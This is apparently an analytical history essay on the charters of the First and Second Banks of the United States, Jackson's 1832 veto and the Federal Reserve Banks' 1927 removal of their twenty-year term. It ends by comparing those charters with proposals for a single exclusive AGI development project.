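In 1811 Congress narrowly refused to renew the charter of the First Bank of the United States, though President Madison would have signed the renewal. In 1816 it chartered the Second Bank on similar terms. Congress voted to renew the Second Bank's charter in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill.

### The charter of 1816

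The Act, which Holdsworth and Dewey reprint, gave the Bank a capital of $35 million and a charter that ran until 3 March 1836. The federal government bought a fifth of the shares, and the president of the United States appointed five of the twenty-five directors. Unlike the First Bank, the Second paid a bonus of $1.5 million for its privileges, in three equal instalments. In return, Congress pledged not to charter any other bank during that time, except in the District of Columbia. The Treasury accepted the Bank's notes for taxes, and the Bank moved public money around the country without charge.

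Some clauses dealt with problems the First Bank had faced. Foreign shareholders could not vote, even in person. The Bank could keep using its corporate name for two years after its charter expired to settle its affairs, extra time that Congress had refused the First Bank in 1811.

The government had to keep its money in the Bank wherever the Bank had an office, unless the Treasury Secretary ordered otherwise and gave Congress his reasons. The executive could therefore take away the Bank's most valuable public business before the charter expired, without amending it.

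### The Bank, the states and the Supreme Court

The public deposits also gave the Bank power over state banks. Like the First Bank, it restrained their lending by presenting their notes and demanding gold or silver in exchange. Importers used these notes to pay customs duties, the source of most federal revenue, so the Bank received a steady supply of them (Hammond, 1947, *Jackson, Biddle, and the Bank of the United States*).

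The system worked only if the Bank was sound. Its first president, William Jones, lent so recklessly that he nearly bankrupted it within three years. His successor, Langdon Cheves, rescued it with severe measures, and many people blamed the Bank for the financial panic of 1819. Nicholas Biddle, who took over in 1823, made the Bank effective again, but he was careless in describing its power. When a Senate committee asked whether the Bank ever oppressed state banks, he answered "never" and added that it could have destroyed nearly all of them.

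Several states tried to tax the Bank's branches heavily, and Maryland's tax reached the Supreme Court in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). The Court ruled that Congress could create the Bank, but it did not require Congress to keep it. The Constitution lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers, which include taxing and borrowing. Chief Justice John Marshall read "necessary" to cover useful means as well as indispensable ones. He considered a bank a useful means of managing public money and left Congress to judge how badly the country needed one. He also struck down Maryland's tax, because "the power to tax involves the power to destroy" (quoted in Garmon, *Andrew Jackson's Veto of the National Bank*).

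### The advice Biddle received

Jackson first attacked the Bank in December 1829, nine months after taking office. He questioned whether it was constitutional and told Congress that it had failed to provide a sound currency. By the usual standards this was untrue, since its notes held their value well. Hammond suggests that by sound currency Jackson meant only gold and silver. A year later Jackson proposed replacing the Bank with a branch of the Treasury that would take deposits but make no loans.

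There were also signs that Jackson might compromise. In 1831 he brought two of the Bank's supporters into his cabinet, Edward Livingston as Secretary of State and Louis McLane as Treasury Secretary. *Correspondence of Nicholas Biddle* records a conversation between Biddle and McLane that October. McLane planned to recommend renewal in his annual report, and said that Jackson had not objected. But he doubted that the Bank should apply before the presidential election of November 1832, because Jackson might take an application as a test of his nerve. McLane thought Jackson would give way more readily once he had won.

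In December a correspondent in Louisville told Biddle about a letter from Jackson's private secretary. The secretary wrote that the president had not pledged to oppose renewal and would approve a charter with proper changes.

Henry Clay, who was running against Jackson, urged Biddle to apply at once, though a year or so earlier he had thought the Bank should wait. On 15 December 1831 he wrote that Jackson would probably sign a bill before the election but might well refuse after being re-elected. Senator Daniel Webster, one of the Bank's lawyers, gave Biddle the same advice.

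Clay wanted the Bank to apply early because, according to Garmon, he believed that forcing Jackson to take a stand on it would embarrass Jackson and win Clay the election. Clay would get the national bank he wanted as part of his economic programme if Jackson signed, and a campaign issue if he refused. The Bank risked much more, because a veto could cost it the charter.

Biddle sent an agent, Thomas Cadwalader, to Washington to count votes.

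| | Members | Cadwalader's count for renewal | Two-thirds needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 213 | 116 | 142 |
| Senate | 48 | 25 | 32 |

McLane told Cadwalader that Jackson would certainly veto a bill passed before the election. Cadwalader noticed that the Bank's friends in Jackson's party all wanted to wait, while those in Clay's party all wanted to apply soon. He thought waiting might raise the Bank's votes in the Senate to 29 or 30. That was still too few to override a veto, so the Bank would need Jackson's signature no matter when it applied.

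### Why Biddle applied four years early

The Bank applied for renewal in January 1832. Biddle explained his reasons to Samuel Smith, a senator who supported both Jackson and the Bank. The shareholders had left the timing to the directors and would blame them for missing a good opportunity. If the present Congress did not act, the next one would not meet until December 1833 and probably would not decide before March 1834, leaving at most two years to close a bank that lent money all over the country. Biddle also saw no reason to expect Jackson to be friendlier after the election, when public opinion could no longer restrain him.

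The argument about time did not account for the session beginning in December 1832, a month after the election, when the same Congress could have taken up the bill. A congressman from Virginia had warned Biddle that this session would be too short, but a bill that already had a majority might still have passed.

Biddle's doubts about Jackson were more reasonable. All the encouraging reports came through people who wanted the Bank to survive or wanted Jackson to avoid the issue. A correspondent in Baltimore told Biddle that Jackson was still the Bank's enemy, whatever his cabinet made him say in public.

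Historians disagree about who persuaded Biddle to apply. The Bank's historian R. C. H. Catterall gave much of the credit to Webster and John Sergeant, Clay's running mate. Reginald McGrane, who edited Biddle's letters, thought Cadwalader's reports mattered more. The letters mostly support McGrane, although Biddle was already leaning towards applying before Cadwalader finished reporting. On 24 December, Biddle wrote that he would apply with a majority of one in each house if he could get a favourable committee report.

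The Bank of England had also obtained early renewals, but usually because a government at war needed its money. In 1832 the Second Bank wanted a quick renewal, but the government had no such need, since the Treasury expected to pay off the whole national debt by March 1833. Biddle argued that the Bank should pay only a small bonus for its new charter because the government was now "very rich instead of being needy". The government's wealth also left him with very little to offer Jackson in exchange for a quick decision.

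### Jackson's terms and the bill

In February 1832 Biddle tried to bargain with Jackson through Charles Jared Ingersoll, a Pennsylvania politician who was lobbying for the Bank. Biddle said the president could write the whole charter himself. Livingston gave Ingersoll a list of Jackson's terms, and Biddle was willing to meet them. The bill Congress eventually passed met only one of those terms in full.

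| Jackson's terms, according to Livingston | The bill of 1832 |
|---|---|
| The government should own no shares in the Bank | The government kept its shares |
| The president should appoint a director at each branch | Not included |
| States should be able to tax the Bank's property | States could only get lists of shareholders living there |
| The Bank should hold no land except for unpaid debts, and sell it by a deadline | Included, with a limit of five years and an exception for its own offices |

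Livingston was not a fully reliable guide to Jackson's intentions. In March he told Ingersoll that Jackson would sign the kind of bill they had discussed, then admitted that he had never heard Jackson say so. By then the Bank's opponents in the House had obtained an investigation of it, which made compromise harder. When Biddle went to Washington in May, Livingston told him it was too late for the administration to take part.

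The bill extended the charter by fifteen years, to 1851. In return the Bank would pay $200,000 a year, or $3 million in all, which was the limit Biddle had privately set for his negotiators. The Bank could open no more than two branches in any state, though it could keep those it already had. Congress could stop it from issuing notes for less than $20 after 1836.

The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 20 on 11 June, and the House by 107 to 85 on 3 July. Jackson told Martin Van Buren, his running mate, that the Bank was "trying to kill me, but I will kill it", according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Second Bank of the United States*. He vetoed the bill on 10 July. Three days later the Senate voted 22 to 19 to override the veto, six votes short of the two-thirds required.

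### What the renewal was worth

Jackson began his veto message by arguing that every exclusive privilege comes at the public's expense, so a government that sells one should get its full market value. He offered two estimates of what the Bank's privilege was worth.

Jackson wrote that everyone agreed the bill would raise the price of the Bank's shares by at least 20 or 30 per cent, even after allowing for the annual payment. Private investors held $28 million of the stock, so a rise of a quarter would give them $7 million.

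Jackson then supposed that the shares would sell for 150 per cent of face value, which would make the private stock worth $42 million, or $14 million above face value. He evidently added the $3 million that the Bank would pay, and put the value of the monopoly at $17 million.

This larger estimate is hard to believe. If investors could earn 6 per cent elsewhere, the private stock would have to earn about $1.44 million a year above that rate for fifteen extra years to make it worth $14 million more than face value. That means the Bank would have to earn its shareholders about 11 per cent a year after paying the government. By Jackson's own figures, its total profits in 1831 were $3.46 million, or 9.9 per cent of its capital.

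Jackson also treated the whole premium as a gift from Congress, although part of it reflected the Bank's existing business and reserves. In 1837, after the federal charter had expired, the Bank agreed to pay $7.9 million for the government's $7 million of stock, so the shares were worth about 13 per cent more than face value without any federal privilege.

Albert Gallatin had valued the First Bank's privileges by counting only dividends above the market rate of interest. The same method can be applied to the Second Bank, whose dividends Jackson put at 7 per cent, but the right market rate is uncertain. The Bank could charge borrowers up to 6 per cent and sometimes lent on good security for 5 per cent or less.

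| Method | Gain to private shareholders |
|---|---|
| Jackson: shares sell for 150 per cent of face value | $14 million |
| Jackson: share price rises by a quarter of face value | $7 million |
| Gallatin's method, with a market rate of 5 per cent | $5.8 million |
| Gallatin's method, with a market rate of 6 per cent | $2.7 million |

The two lower figures are values in 1836, when the extension would have begun, and assume that the Bank could keep its dividend at 7 per cent while making the annual payments. Together, those payments were worth about $2 million in that year. On the lowest estimate, the government would have received about two-fifths of the monopoly profit, close to the share Gallatin had expected from the First Bank. If Jackson's $7 million was right, the government would have received only about a fifth.

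Jackson therefore exaggerated the gift but was probably right that there was one. Hammond quotes Catterall's verdict that the economic reasoning in the message was "beneath contempt", which seems too harsh on this point. Jackson also suggested a better way to set the price when he asked why Congress did not sell a new bank's stock to the highest bidders and put the premium into the Treasury. A group of wealthy citizens had already offered to take the charter on better terms, but Congress had set the offer aside. In 1698, Parliament had used a rival bid to get far more money than the old East India Company wanted to pay.

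### Foreign owners

Foreigners, mostly British, held $8.4 million of the Bank's stock, or 30 per cent of the privately held shares. Foreign stockholders could not vote, so Jackson argued that control would pass to fewer and fewer Americans as more stock went abroad. He also feared that the Bank would help Britain in a war with the United States.

Jackson argued that the bill made foreign ownership of the Bank's stock more likely. It would give states lists of resident shareholders, whom they could then tax, typically at 1 per cent a year, while foreigners would pay nothing. Jackson calculated that this difference would make the stock worth 10 or 15 per cent more to a foreigner. His arithmetic was about right, since a tax of $1 a year on a $100 share comes to $15 over fifteen years, or $9.70 after discounting at 6 per cent. But Congress could have fixed the problem by changing one section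 of the bill.

It is unclear how much foreign ownership really worried Jackson. According to Biddle's notes from October 1831, McLane said that Jackson had called the same objection to the First Bank unfounded.

Jackson also complained that most of the interest western borrowers paid went to shareholders in the East and in Europe. Nine western and south-western states had produced nearly half of the Bank's profits in 1831, but their residents held only $140,200 of its stock.

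### The Constitution and the Court

In *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States*, Jackson denied that the Supreme Court had settled whether the Bank was constitutional. He argued that officials swear to support the Constitution as they understand it, so Congress and the president must decide for themselves whether a bill is constitutional, just as judges do when a case comes before them. This was narrower than a claim that he could ignore a court's order, since he was only deciding whether to approve a new bill.

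Jackson then used Marshall's reasoning against the Bank. The Court had let the legislature judge how necessary a bank was. Because the president takes part in legislation, Jackson concluded that he could examine each of the Bank's powers and reject any that were unnecessary. He objected to its exemption from state taxes and to Congress's promise to charter no rival.

Jackson's argument about the promise applies well beyond banking. He reasoned that if Congress could create one bank, it could create two whenever the country needed them, and that every later Congress had the same power. The Congress of 1816 had taken that power from its successors for twenty years. Jackson wrote that legislators could use their own discretion, but "they may not limit the discretion of their successors".

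If Jackson was right that one Congress cannot bind later ones, no Congress could give a company a dependable exclusive right for a term of years. But governments bind their successors whenever they borrow money, and Jackson did not explain why a pledge to a bank was different. He also never asked Congress to break the pledge of 1816, and only refused to extend it.

### Equal treatment and the case for an ending

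Under the bill, a state bank in Philadelphia could pay a debt to the Bank with notes from the Bank's St Louis branch. A merchant or mechanic could not, and might have to sell the notes at a discount. Jackson thought this small privilege showed what was wrong with the whole bill. He wrote that people would always differ in talent and wealth, but that government should not add "artificial distinctions" that made the rich richer. He said that farmers, mechanics and labourers, who could not get such favours for themselves, had a right to complain.

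Supporters of the Bank warned that closing it would hurt borrowers when it called in their loans. Jackson replied that the Bank had nearly four years to wind up. He added that the supporters' argument would be just as strong at every future expiry, so anyone who accepted it would have to accept a perpetual Bank. This second point is a good objection to renewing a charter just to avoid disruption, but it does not show that the disruption would be small.

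Jackson also complained that the Bank had applied too early, before Congress could investigate it fully and voters could give their opinion. The National Humanities Institute's *In the Senate, July 10, 1832* includes Clay's reply that Jackson had invited Congress to consider the Bank in three annual messages, and had said in 1829 that no time would be "too soon" to settle the question. Clay was right about the messages, but Jackson had been asking Congress to change or replace the Bank, and the bill did little of either.

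### The election and the deposits

Biddle thought the veto message would discredit Jackson and had 30,000 copies printed. Trapani's *The Bank War* cites an estimate that the Bank spent $48,287 on printing in 1831 and 1832, up from $9,982 in the previous two years. Biddle saw nothing wrong with paying newspapers to print the Bank's arguments, and compared it to a grocer advertising fresh figs. The Bank also lent money to influential editors and congressmen. Dewey finds that the Bank's central management had stayed out of politics until Jackson attacked it, but Jackson could now say that a company holding the public's money was using its own money to influence an election.

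Jackson beat Clay by 219 electoral votes to 49. His share of the popular vote fell slightly from 1828, so the veto may have lost him some support. But he took the result as permission to act against the Bank before its charter expired.

Jackson decided to stop keeping public money in the Bank. Only the Treasury Secretary could give the order, and McLane, who held the post, refused because he thought the money was safest there. Jackson moved him to the State Department and appointed William Duane, a known opponent of the Bank, who also refused. In September 1833 Jackson dismissed Duane and replaced him with Roger Taney, the Attorney General. Taney ordered collectors to put new revenue in selected state banks, while the Treasury gradually spent the about $9 million it still had in the Bank.

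The charter allowed such an order, but Jackson's critics argued that Congress had given the decision to the Secretary, and that Jackson had taken it over by dismissing anyone who disagreed. The Senate censured Jackson in 1834, but the House, where his party had a majority, supported him. The Bank still had its charter and exclusive privilege, but it had lost the flow of state banknotes that let it restrain other banks.

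### The credit squeeze

Biddle began reducing the Bank's loans in the summer of 1833. Trapani reports that Biddle took about $6 million out of circulation before Taney's order and another $5.5 million by the end of the year. The total was more than $18 million in five months, roughly twice the deposits at stake. Businesses failed, and Congress received a flood of petitions asking for the return of the deposits.

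Hammond accepts that Biddle cut lending partly out of resentment, but points out that a bank about to lose its deposits and charter has to lend less. The First Bank had also called in loans in 1810, and its opponents accused it of trying to frighten Congress.

The size of the reduction suggests that Biddle wanted more than safety, and so do Dewey's figures for later years. The Bank's loans, excluding bills of exchange, fell from about $50 million in 1832 to $39 million in 1834 and $35 million in 1835. They then rose to $40 million in 1836, the year its federal charter expired. If the Bank had been reducing its loans only because it had to close, they would have kept falling.

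At first the squeeze worked as Biddle hoped. But when businessmen came to Jackson for help, he told them to go to Biddle, because "Biddle has all the money". The governors of Pennsylvania and New York, who had both supported the Bank, turned against it in early 1834. Biddle began to relax the squeeze by May, but by then he had lost any chance of winning two-thirds of Congress. He had shown people who doubted Jackson's warnings what the Bank could do to them.

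### Why Jackson won

Hammond gives the state banks most of the credit for defeating the Second Bank. The country had 31 banks in 1801 and 329 in 1829, so the Second Bank had many more rivals than the First. The state banks resented its control over their lending, and many had ties to Jackson's party, especially in New York. Hammond thinks they did more than the farmers and workers who distrusted all paper money. He finds it ironic that these opponents of banking destroyed the one institution restraining the banks.

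Dewey thinks the state banks' hostility was important only in some states. In New York, they wanted the large customs revenue that went into the Bank's local branch, which was controlled from Philadelphia. He attributes Jackson's re-election to the president's general popularity and his position on the tariff and monopolies.

The state banks' influence is easier to see after the veto than before it. They could not stop Congress from passing the bill, and Pennsylvania's legislature, which had opposed the First Bank in 1811, almost unanimously supported the Second. But Jackson could not have moved the deposits if other banks had not been willing and able to take them.

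The charter's fixed expiry date mattered at least as much, as it had in 1811. Because the charter would lapse unless renewed, Jackson only had to veto the renewal bill and keep the support of just over a third of one chamber to prevent an override. Without an expiry date, he would have needed Congress, which had just voted to keep the Bank, to pass a law abolishing it.

Biddle's early application probably made the outcome worse for the Bank, though nobody can know whether Jackson would have signed a bill in 1833. Applying after the election would have removed one of Jackson's reasons for refusing. Applying early also gave Jackson an electoral victory over the Bank while its charter had more than three years left, and he used that time to move the federal deposits.

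### The Pennsylvania charter

In February 1836, about two weeks before its federal charter expired, the Bank obtained a new charter from Pennsylvania, which the First Bank had failed to do. It had to pay heavily for the charter. Dewey thinks the terms were so bad that the legislators must have been either corrupt or ignorant of sound banking.

The shareholders therefore kept their business and about $28 million of capital, but lost their national charter, the public deposits and Congress's promise not to create a rival. The federal government received $7.9 million for its shares and more than $7 million in dividends over twenty years. Estimates of its net gain range from about $6 million to $8 million.

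### Did the Bank's end cause the crisis of 1837?

In May 1837, fourteen months after the federal charter expired, banks throughout the country stopped exchanging their notes for coin. Hammond largely blames Jackson. By moving the deposits, Jackson ended the Bank's control over state banks and gave them more money to lend. By 1837 there were 788 banks, 140 per cent more than when he took office. He tried to stop the boom by ordering buyers of public land to pay in gold or silver, a measure Hammond calls crude and late.

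Trapani reports that more recent scholars give greater weight to forces outside the United States. The economist Peter Temin made the best-known case for this view in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969). He found that American banks had not run down their reserves after the veto. In his account, prices rose because silver came in from Mexico and British investors lent heavily. The boom ended when the Bank of England tightened credit and the price of cotton fell.

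If Temin is right about reserves, Hammond's explanation is much weaker, because reckless state banks should have held less coin for each dollar of notes. Biddle also probably would not have restrained the boom. Western borrowers' debt to the Bank rose from $11 million in 1829 to $31 million in 1832. Between March 1831 and March 1832, the Bank's coin fell from $12 million to $6.8 million, while its notes in circulation rose from about $18.5 million to $23.7 million. A large national bank had not prevented the American panic of 1819 or the English panic of 1825.

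The Bank's end may still have made the crisis worse. No other institution could present state banks' notes for payment on the same scale, or lend to sound banks when everyone wanted coin at once.

### The failure of 1841

Biddle came out of the panic with his reputation intact. He argued that banks should delay paying in coin so that debtors had time to recover, and he used the Bank's money to support the price of cotton. In July 1838 the Treasury, short of money, accepted a credit of $4 million to $5 million on the Bank's books as advance payment for the government's shares. The Bank again held public money for a while, five years after Jackson had stopped depositing it there. Biddle retired in March 1839, saying that the Bank was very prosperous.

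It stopped payment that autumn, resumed, and stopped again. In 1841 it passed to trustees for liquidation. The shareholders took Biddle to court over cotton advances and unexplained spending. In 1842 a court found no evidence of fraud, partly because the directors had known about and approved the transactions. He died in 1844 with another lawsuit still open.

Hammond argues that the failure made Jackson look right and Biddle wrong, and that this was unfair to the national bank. The bank that failed had a state charter, no public deposits and no means of regulating other banks. But it kept Biddle as president until 1839 and had most of the national bank's capital, so its failure raises some doubt about how safe a renewed national bank would have been under him. Hammond thinks Biddle should have resigned and let the Bank close after it lost the deposits. The First Bank's shareholders had recovered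 almost all their capital when it closed.

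## The Federal Reserve Banks and the end of their twenty-year term in 1927

After the Second Bank's federal charter ended in 1836, the United States had no similar national bank until Congress created the Federal Reserve Banks in December 1913. Congress gave the new banks twenty-year charters too, but it removed the time limit in February 1927, about seven years before the charters would have expired.

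### The clause of 1913

The *Federal Reserve Act* (1913) provided for between eight and twelve districts, each with one Reserve Bank. It gave each bank "succession for a period of twenty years from its organization", which meant that the bank would exist as a corporation for that long unless Congress dissolved it sooner or it forfeited its franchise by breaking the law. Twelve Reserve Banks opened on 16 November 1914, so their terms would run out in 1934.

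The limit mirrored the twenty-year charters of the First and Second Banks, according to *McFadden Act of 1927*, a history by Richardson, Park and colleagues published by the Federal Reserve. People knew that both banks had lost their charters when their terms ended. Fear of concentrated power also shaped the rest of the design. Congress chose a decentralised system because the public did not want too much power on Wall Street or in Washington, according to the Kansas City Fed's *The Political History of Central Banking in the United States*.

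The drafters of 1913 probably also modelled the wording on the law for *national banks*, which were ordinary commercial banks with federal charters. The handbook *National banking under the Federal Reserve System* notes that a law of 1864 gave each of these banks twenty years from its date of organisation. Congress extended their lives by twenty years in 1882 and again in 1902. Renewal had therefore been routine for national banks, although it had failed for both the First and Second Banks. The clause reads more like the 1864 law, but a central bank was much more likely to meet the kind of opposition that ended those two banks.

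Unlike the charters of 1791 and 1816, the clause let Congress dissolve a Reserve Bank at any time. The Senate had rejected a similar power over the First Bank. The Reserve Banks' twenty-year term was a maximum with no guaranteed minimum, so Congress kept its power to abolish them when it removed the limit in 1927. The change meant only that the Banks would continue if Congress did nothing.

### A privilege with little profit in it

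The Reserve Banks' privilege was exclusive in that each was the only one in its district. They held reserves for member banks, lent to them and issued a new currency, Federal Reserve notes. Every national bank had to buy stock in its local Reserve Bank and would forfeit its charter if it did not join within a year.

The owners of the Federal Reserve Banks could gain much less than the owners of a private monopoly. Member banks owned the stock but could not sell it, and their dividend could not exceed 6 per cent a year. Half of any further profit went into a surplus fund until the fund equalled 40 per cent of the paid-in capital, and the government took the rest as a franchise tax. If a Reserve Bank closed, its stockholders would get back the face value of their stock and any dividends due, and the government would get the rest.

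These rules dealt with Andrew Jackson's complaint that renewing the Second Bank's charter would hand its shareholders millions of dollars, because renewal could not raise the price of stock that nobody could sell. The Reserve Banks also made little profit to bargain over. George McLean, who chaired the Senate's banking committee, said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the Sixty-Ninth Congress* (1926) that all twelve banks together had earned less than $10 million the year before.

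Member banks and the federal government shared control of the Reserve Banks. Member banks elected six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors, but three of the six had to work in commerce, farming or industry and could not be officers or employees of any bank. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington appointed the other three directors. The president chose five of the Board's seven members, and the other two were the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks.

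In the same debate, Senator William King of Utah complained that the Reserve Banks paid unusually high salaries and put up expensive buildings because they had more money than they needed. He also pointed out that they could avoid the franchise tax by charging member banks less for loans. The cap on dividends kept the owners from taking the monopoly profit but did not ensure that the public received it.

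### Banks that could leave

A national bank could leave the system by exchanging its federal charter for a state one. State banks could choose whether to join, and most did not. In the 1920s, members made up about a third of commercial banks and held about half of all bank assets, according to Richardson and colleagues.

Banks had several reasons to leave the Federal Reserve System. Members faced stricter rules on capital and lending, and earned no interest on the reserves they kept at the Reserve Banks. In some states, state banks could open branches while national banks generally could not. McLean gave the Senate figures that add up to 290 national banks leaving the System between 1919 and 1925 to reorganise as non-members. He admitted that he did not know how many had left because of the branching rules.

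Evidence in the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Hearings before a Subcomittee of the Committee on Banking and Currency* described a longer decline in national banks' size relative to state banks and trust companies. In 1904 national banks had about $7.0 billion in resources, compared with $5.2 billion for state banks and trust companies. By 1924 national banks had $21.7 billion and the state institutions had $23.7 billion. In the last seven years of that period, 515 national banks, with about a tenth of the national system's capital, merged into state banks or took state charters.

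Only national banks had to belong to the Federal Reserve System, so their decline also threatened the Reserve Banks. The Reserve Banks had to persuade members to stay, whereas the East India Company could use warships and courts to keep interlopers out. The bill that eventually removed the Reserve Banks' term was mainly meant to make a national charter more attractive.

### Who asked for the change

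Louis McFadden, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House banking committee, introduced the bill. At a hearing recorded in *Consolidation of National Banking Associations*, he said he had been trying to organise the bill's supporters, and he listed senior officers of the American Bankers Association among those present.

In 1922 the House passed a bill to make national banks perpetual, but the banks ended up with a term of ninety-nine years. In a referendum of April 1925, the National Chamber of Commerce called for national banks to have "indeterminate charters", which Congress could still end whenever it wished.

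It is less clear who first proposed the same treatment for the Reserve Banks. The House bill did not mention their term. The Senate added the change as amendment 38, and the June 1926 conference report, printed as the House of Representatives' *Amendments to Banking Laws* (1926), names no sponsor. The bill already gave national banks open-ended terms, so senators may have extended the idea to the Reserve Banks. Carter Glass of Virginia, one of the Senate's negotiators, had steered the Federal Reserve Act through the House in 1913 and had good reason to want its banks to last.

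### The fight over branches

Most of the controversy was about branch banking. The House had adopted the Hull amendments, which applied to states that did not allow branches when the bill became law. If one of these states later allowed them, its national banks and other members of the Federal Reserve System still could not open any. Senator Walter Edge of New Jersey said this would affect twenty-six states.

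Supporters of the Hull amendments feared that, without them, big-city banks would press state legislatures to allow branches and then drive out small independent banks. Seven bankers' associations, which said they represented about 9,000 Midwestern institutions, called branch banking "a monopolistic practice" in a telegram. McLean and Glass replied that the amendments would punish member banks for a state's decision. If a state allowed branches, non-members could open them throughout the state, while national banks could not open one even in their own city.

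The Senate removed the Hull amendments, and in June 1926 negotiators from the two chambers settled most of their other differences. The House negotiators agreed to extend the Reserve Banks' terms on the conditions that the extension run fifty years beyond the original terms and that a joint committee of Congress investigate whether federal banking laws had affected commodity prices since 1914.

The inquiry was probably a concession to members who blamed the Reserve Banks for the fall in prices after 1920, which had ruined many farmers. In the Senate debate the month before, Thomas Heflin of Alabama had accused the Federal Reserve Board of working with New York bankers to bring on a panic in 1920. The concession was small, since the committee could spend no more than $2,000.

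| Version | When the Reserve Banks' term would end |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Act, 1913 | 1934 |
| House bill, 1926 | 1934, because the bill left the term alone |
| Senate bill, 1926 | When Congress dissolved them |
| Conference agreement, June 1926 | 1984, with an inquiry into prices |
| McFadden Act, February 1927 | When Congress dissolved them |

The negotiators' disagreement over bank branches held up everything else. In January 1927 they reported in a second *Amendments to Banking Laws* (1927) that they were still "unable to agree". Five days later the House conceded, voting 228 to 166 for a version of the Senate's branch rules (Voteview).

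The bill still had to get back through the Senate before that Congress ended on 4 March, and its opponents could have kept talking until then. Senators voted to close the debate, which they had done only twice before since adopting a rule for this in 1917, according to Time magazine. They passed the bill the next day, 16 February, by 71 votes to 17. According to Voteview, that vote also covered amendment 38. President Calvin Coolidge signed the bill on 25 February.

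In the final law, Congress allowed each Reserve Bank to continue "until dissolved by Act of Congress" and kept the rule that a bank could forfeit its franchise by breaking the law. It dropped both the fifty-year limit and the inquiry. Neither conference report contains an explanation, but the Senate's original wording may have survived because the June 1926 agreement was part of a package that was never completed.

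National banks could now open branches in their home cities wherever state law allowed it. They could open none in places with fewer than 25,000 people, one in cities of up to 50,000, and two in cities of up to 100,000. State banks in the Federal Reserve System could keep the branches they already had, but had to give up any they later opened outside their home cities. Congress also gave national banks broader powers to lend on real estate.

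Richardson and colleagues attribute the new charter to the Federal Reserve's success. They write that by the mid-1920s bankers, businessmen and politicians agreed it had achieved its goals, and that Congress acted early to remove uncertainty. This account is broadly plausible, but Heflin's attack and the proposed inquiry show that not everyone agreed. The votes are also a poor measure of support for a permanent Federal Reserve, because the House vote was about branches, and a senator who wanted the new branch rules had to accept the open-ended term too.

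The Reserve Banks paid nothing for the change. In 1832 the Second Bank had offered $3 million to extend its charter by fifteen years. In 1927, however, the government already had a claim on the Reserve Banks' surplus profits, so it did not need to bargain for a share.

### The review that would have come in 1934

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and in March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for several days. Under the 1913 clause, the Reserve Banks' charters would have expired in 1934.

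Richardson and colleagues suggest that Congress might have decided differently during the Depression, and the Federal Reserve as it now exists might not have survived. As with the First and Second Banks, a majority in either chamber could have blocked renewal, or a president backed by 33 of the 96 senators. A smaller group might have delayed a renewal bill until the charters expired, as opponents could have done to the whole McFadden bill if the Senate had not ended debate.

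The Reserve Banks also had determined enemies by then. In June 1932 McFadden, whose name was on the law that made them permanent, denounced them in the House as corrupt.

A dispute over renewal could have done harm even if the charters were eventually renewed. The First and Second Banks both called in loans as their charters neared expiration. If the Reserve Banks had reduced their lending for the same reason in 1932 or 1933, they would have withdrawn help from other banks during a banking collapse. Doubt alone about renewal might have led some member banks to leave.

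The argument for keeping the expiry date is that it would have made Congress examine the Reserve Banks when their record most needed it. Economists later blamed them for much of the collapse, because they did too little to stop bank failures and let the money supply shrink. Before the charters expired, the Reserve Banks and their supporters would have had to explain this record and win votes for a new charter, and critics could have demanded changes in return. Once Congress removed the date in 1927, critics had to win the votes for any change themselves.

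But Congress reviewed the system in the 1930s even without a deadline. In March 1932 senators held hearings (Senate Committee on Banking and Currency, *Operation of the National and Federal Reserve Banking Systems*, 1932) on a bill to change how the Reserve Banks used their assets. The Banking Act of 1933 created federal deposit insurance and separated deposit banking from investment banking. In 1935 Congress gave the Board in Washington much more control over the Reserve Banks. Conti-Brown (2016) argues that the Federal Reserve had several "founding moments", and that the debates of 1913 deserve no special place among them.

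A crisis therefore prompted much of the review that an expiry date might have forced, as crises had for the East India Company in 1773 and 1858. The loss of the date probably mattered more in quieter decades, when no emergency forced a review but a deadline could have. Parliament had accepted the same risk when it left the Bank of England's charter open-ended after 1844 and the Company's rule in India after 1853.

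What Congress would have done in 1934 can only be guessed. It strengthened the system in 1933 and 1935, which suggests that it would have renewed the charters with changes. But the Reserve Banks' existence was not at stake in those reforms, and their opponents might have asked for much more if the charters had been about to expire. The dispute might also have come earlier. The First Bank's shareholders applied for renewal three years before expiry and the Second Bank applied four years before, which for the Reserve Banks would have meant 1930 or 1931, before the worst of the collapse.

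In 1927 Congress could also have extended the Reserve Banks' term, rather than keeping the expiry date or removing it. The fifty-year extension agreed in June 1926 would have carried the banks past the Depression and still required Congress to decide on them again by 1984. The Federal Reserve continues to operate under the 1927 clause, which sets no date for renewal.

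## Proposals for an exclusive AGI project and the chartered-company comparison

Most proposals for a single body to develop AGI do not specify who could end its exclusive right or how, whereas Congress can end the Federal Reserve Banks at any time by passing a law. Only one of the main proposals sets a deadline for reconsidering the arrangement, and it does not explain what would happen if the deadline passed without agreement.

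### The main proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty organisation that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar chose the satellite organisation Intelsat as a more commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). MacAskill then drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026).

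*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes leaving development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The model does not require a global ban on rivals, but it allows for a version in which a government licenses only one firm. That version is the closest of the proposals to a chartered company.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Bostrom's single-firm version |
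|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the right | Member states, by treaty | Member states, by treaty | The host government, by licence |
| How it keeps rivals out | A global ban on large training runs, and chip controls | Members need approval for large training runs; uncooperative countries lose AI-related trade | No licences for rivals at home, and pressure on other countries |
| How long it lasts | Not stated | Until permanent terms replace it, by 2045 at the latest | An "intermediate stage" with no date |
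| Who can end it | Not stated | Not stated, though two-thirds of votes can amend the treaty | The host can halt development but promises not to nationalise the firm |

MAGIC would have banned everyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Governments would have made cloud-computing companies block larger training runs. They would also have restricted exports of advanced chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could then gather enough chips to train a leading model.

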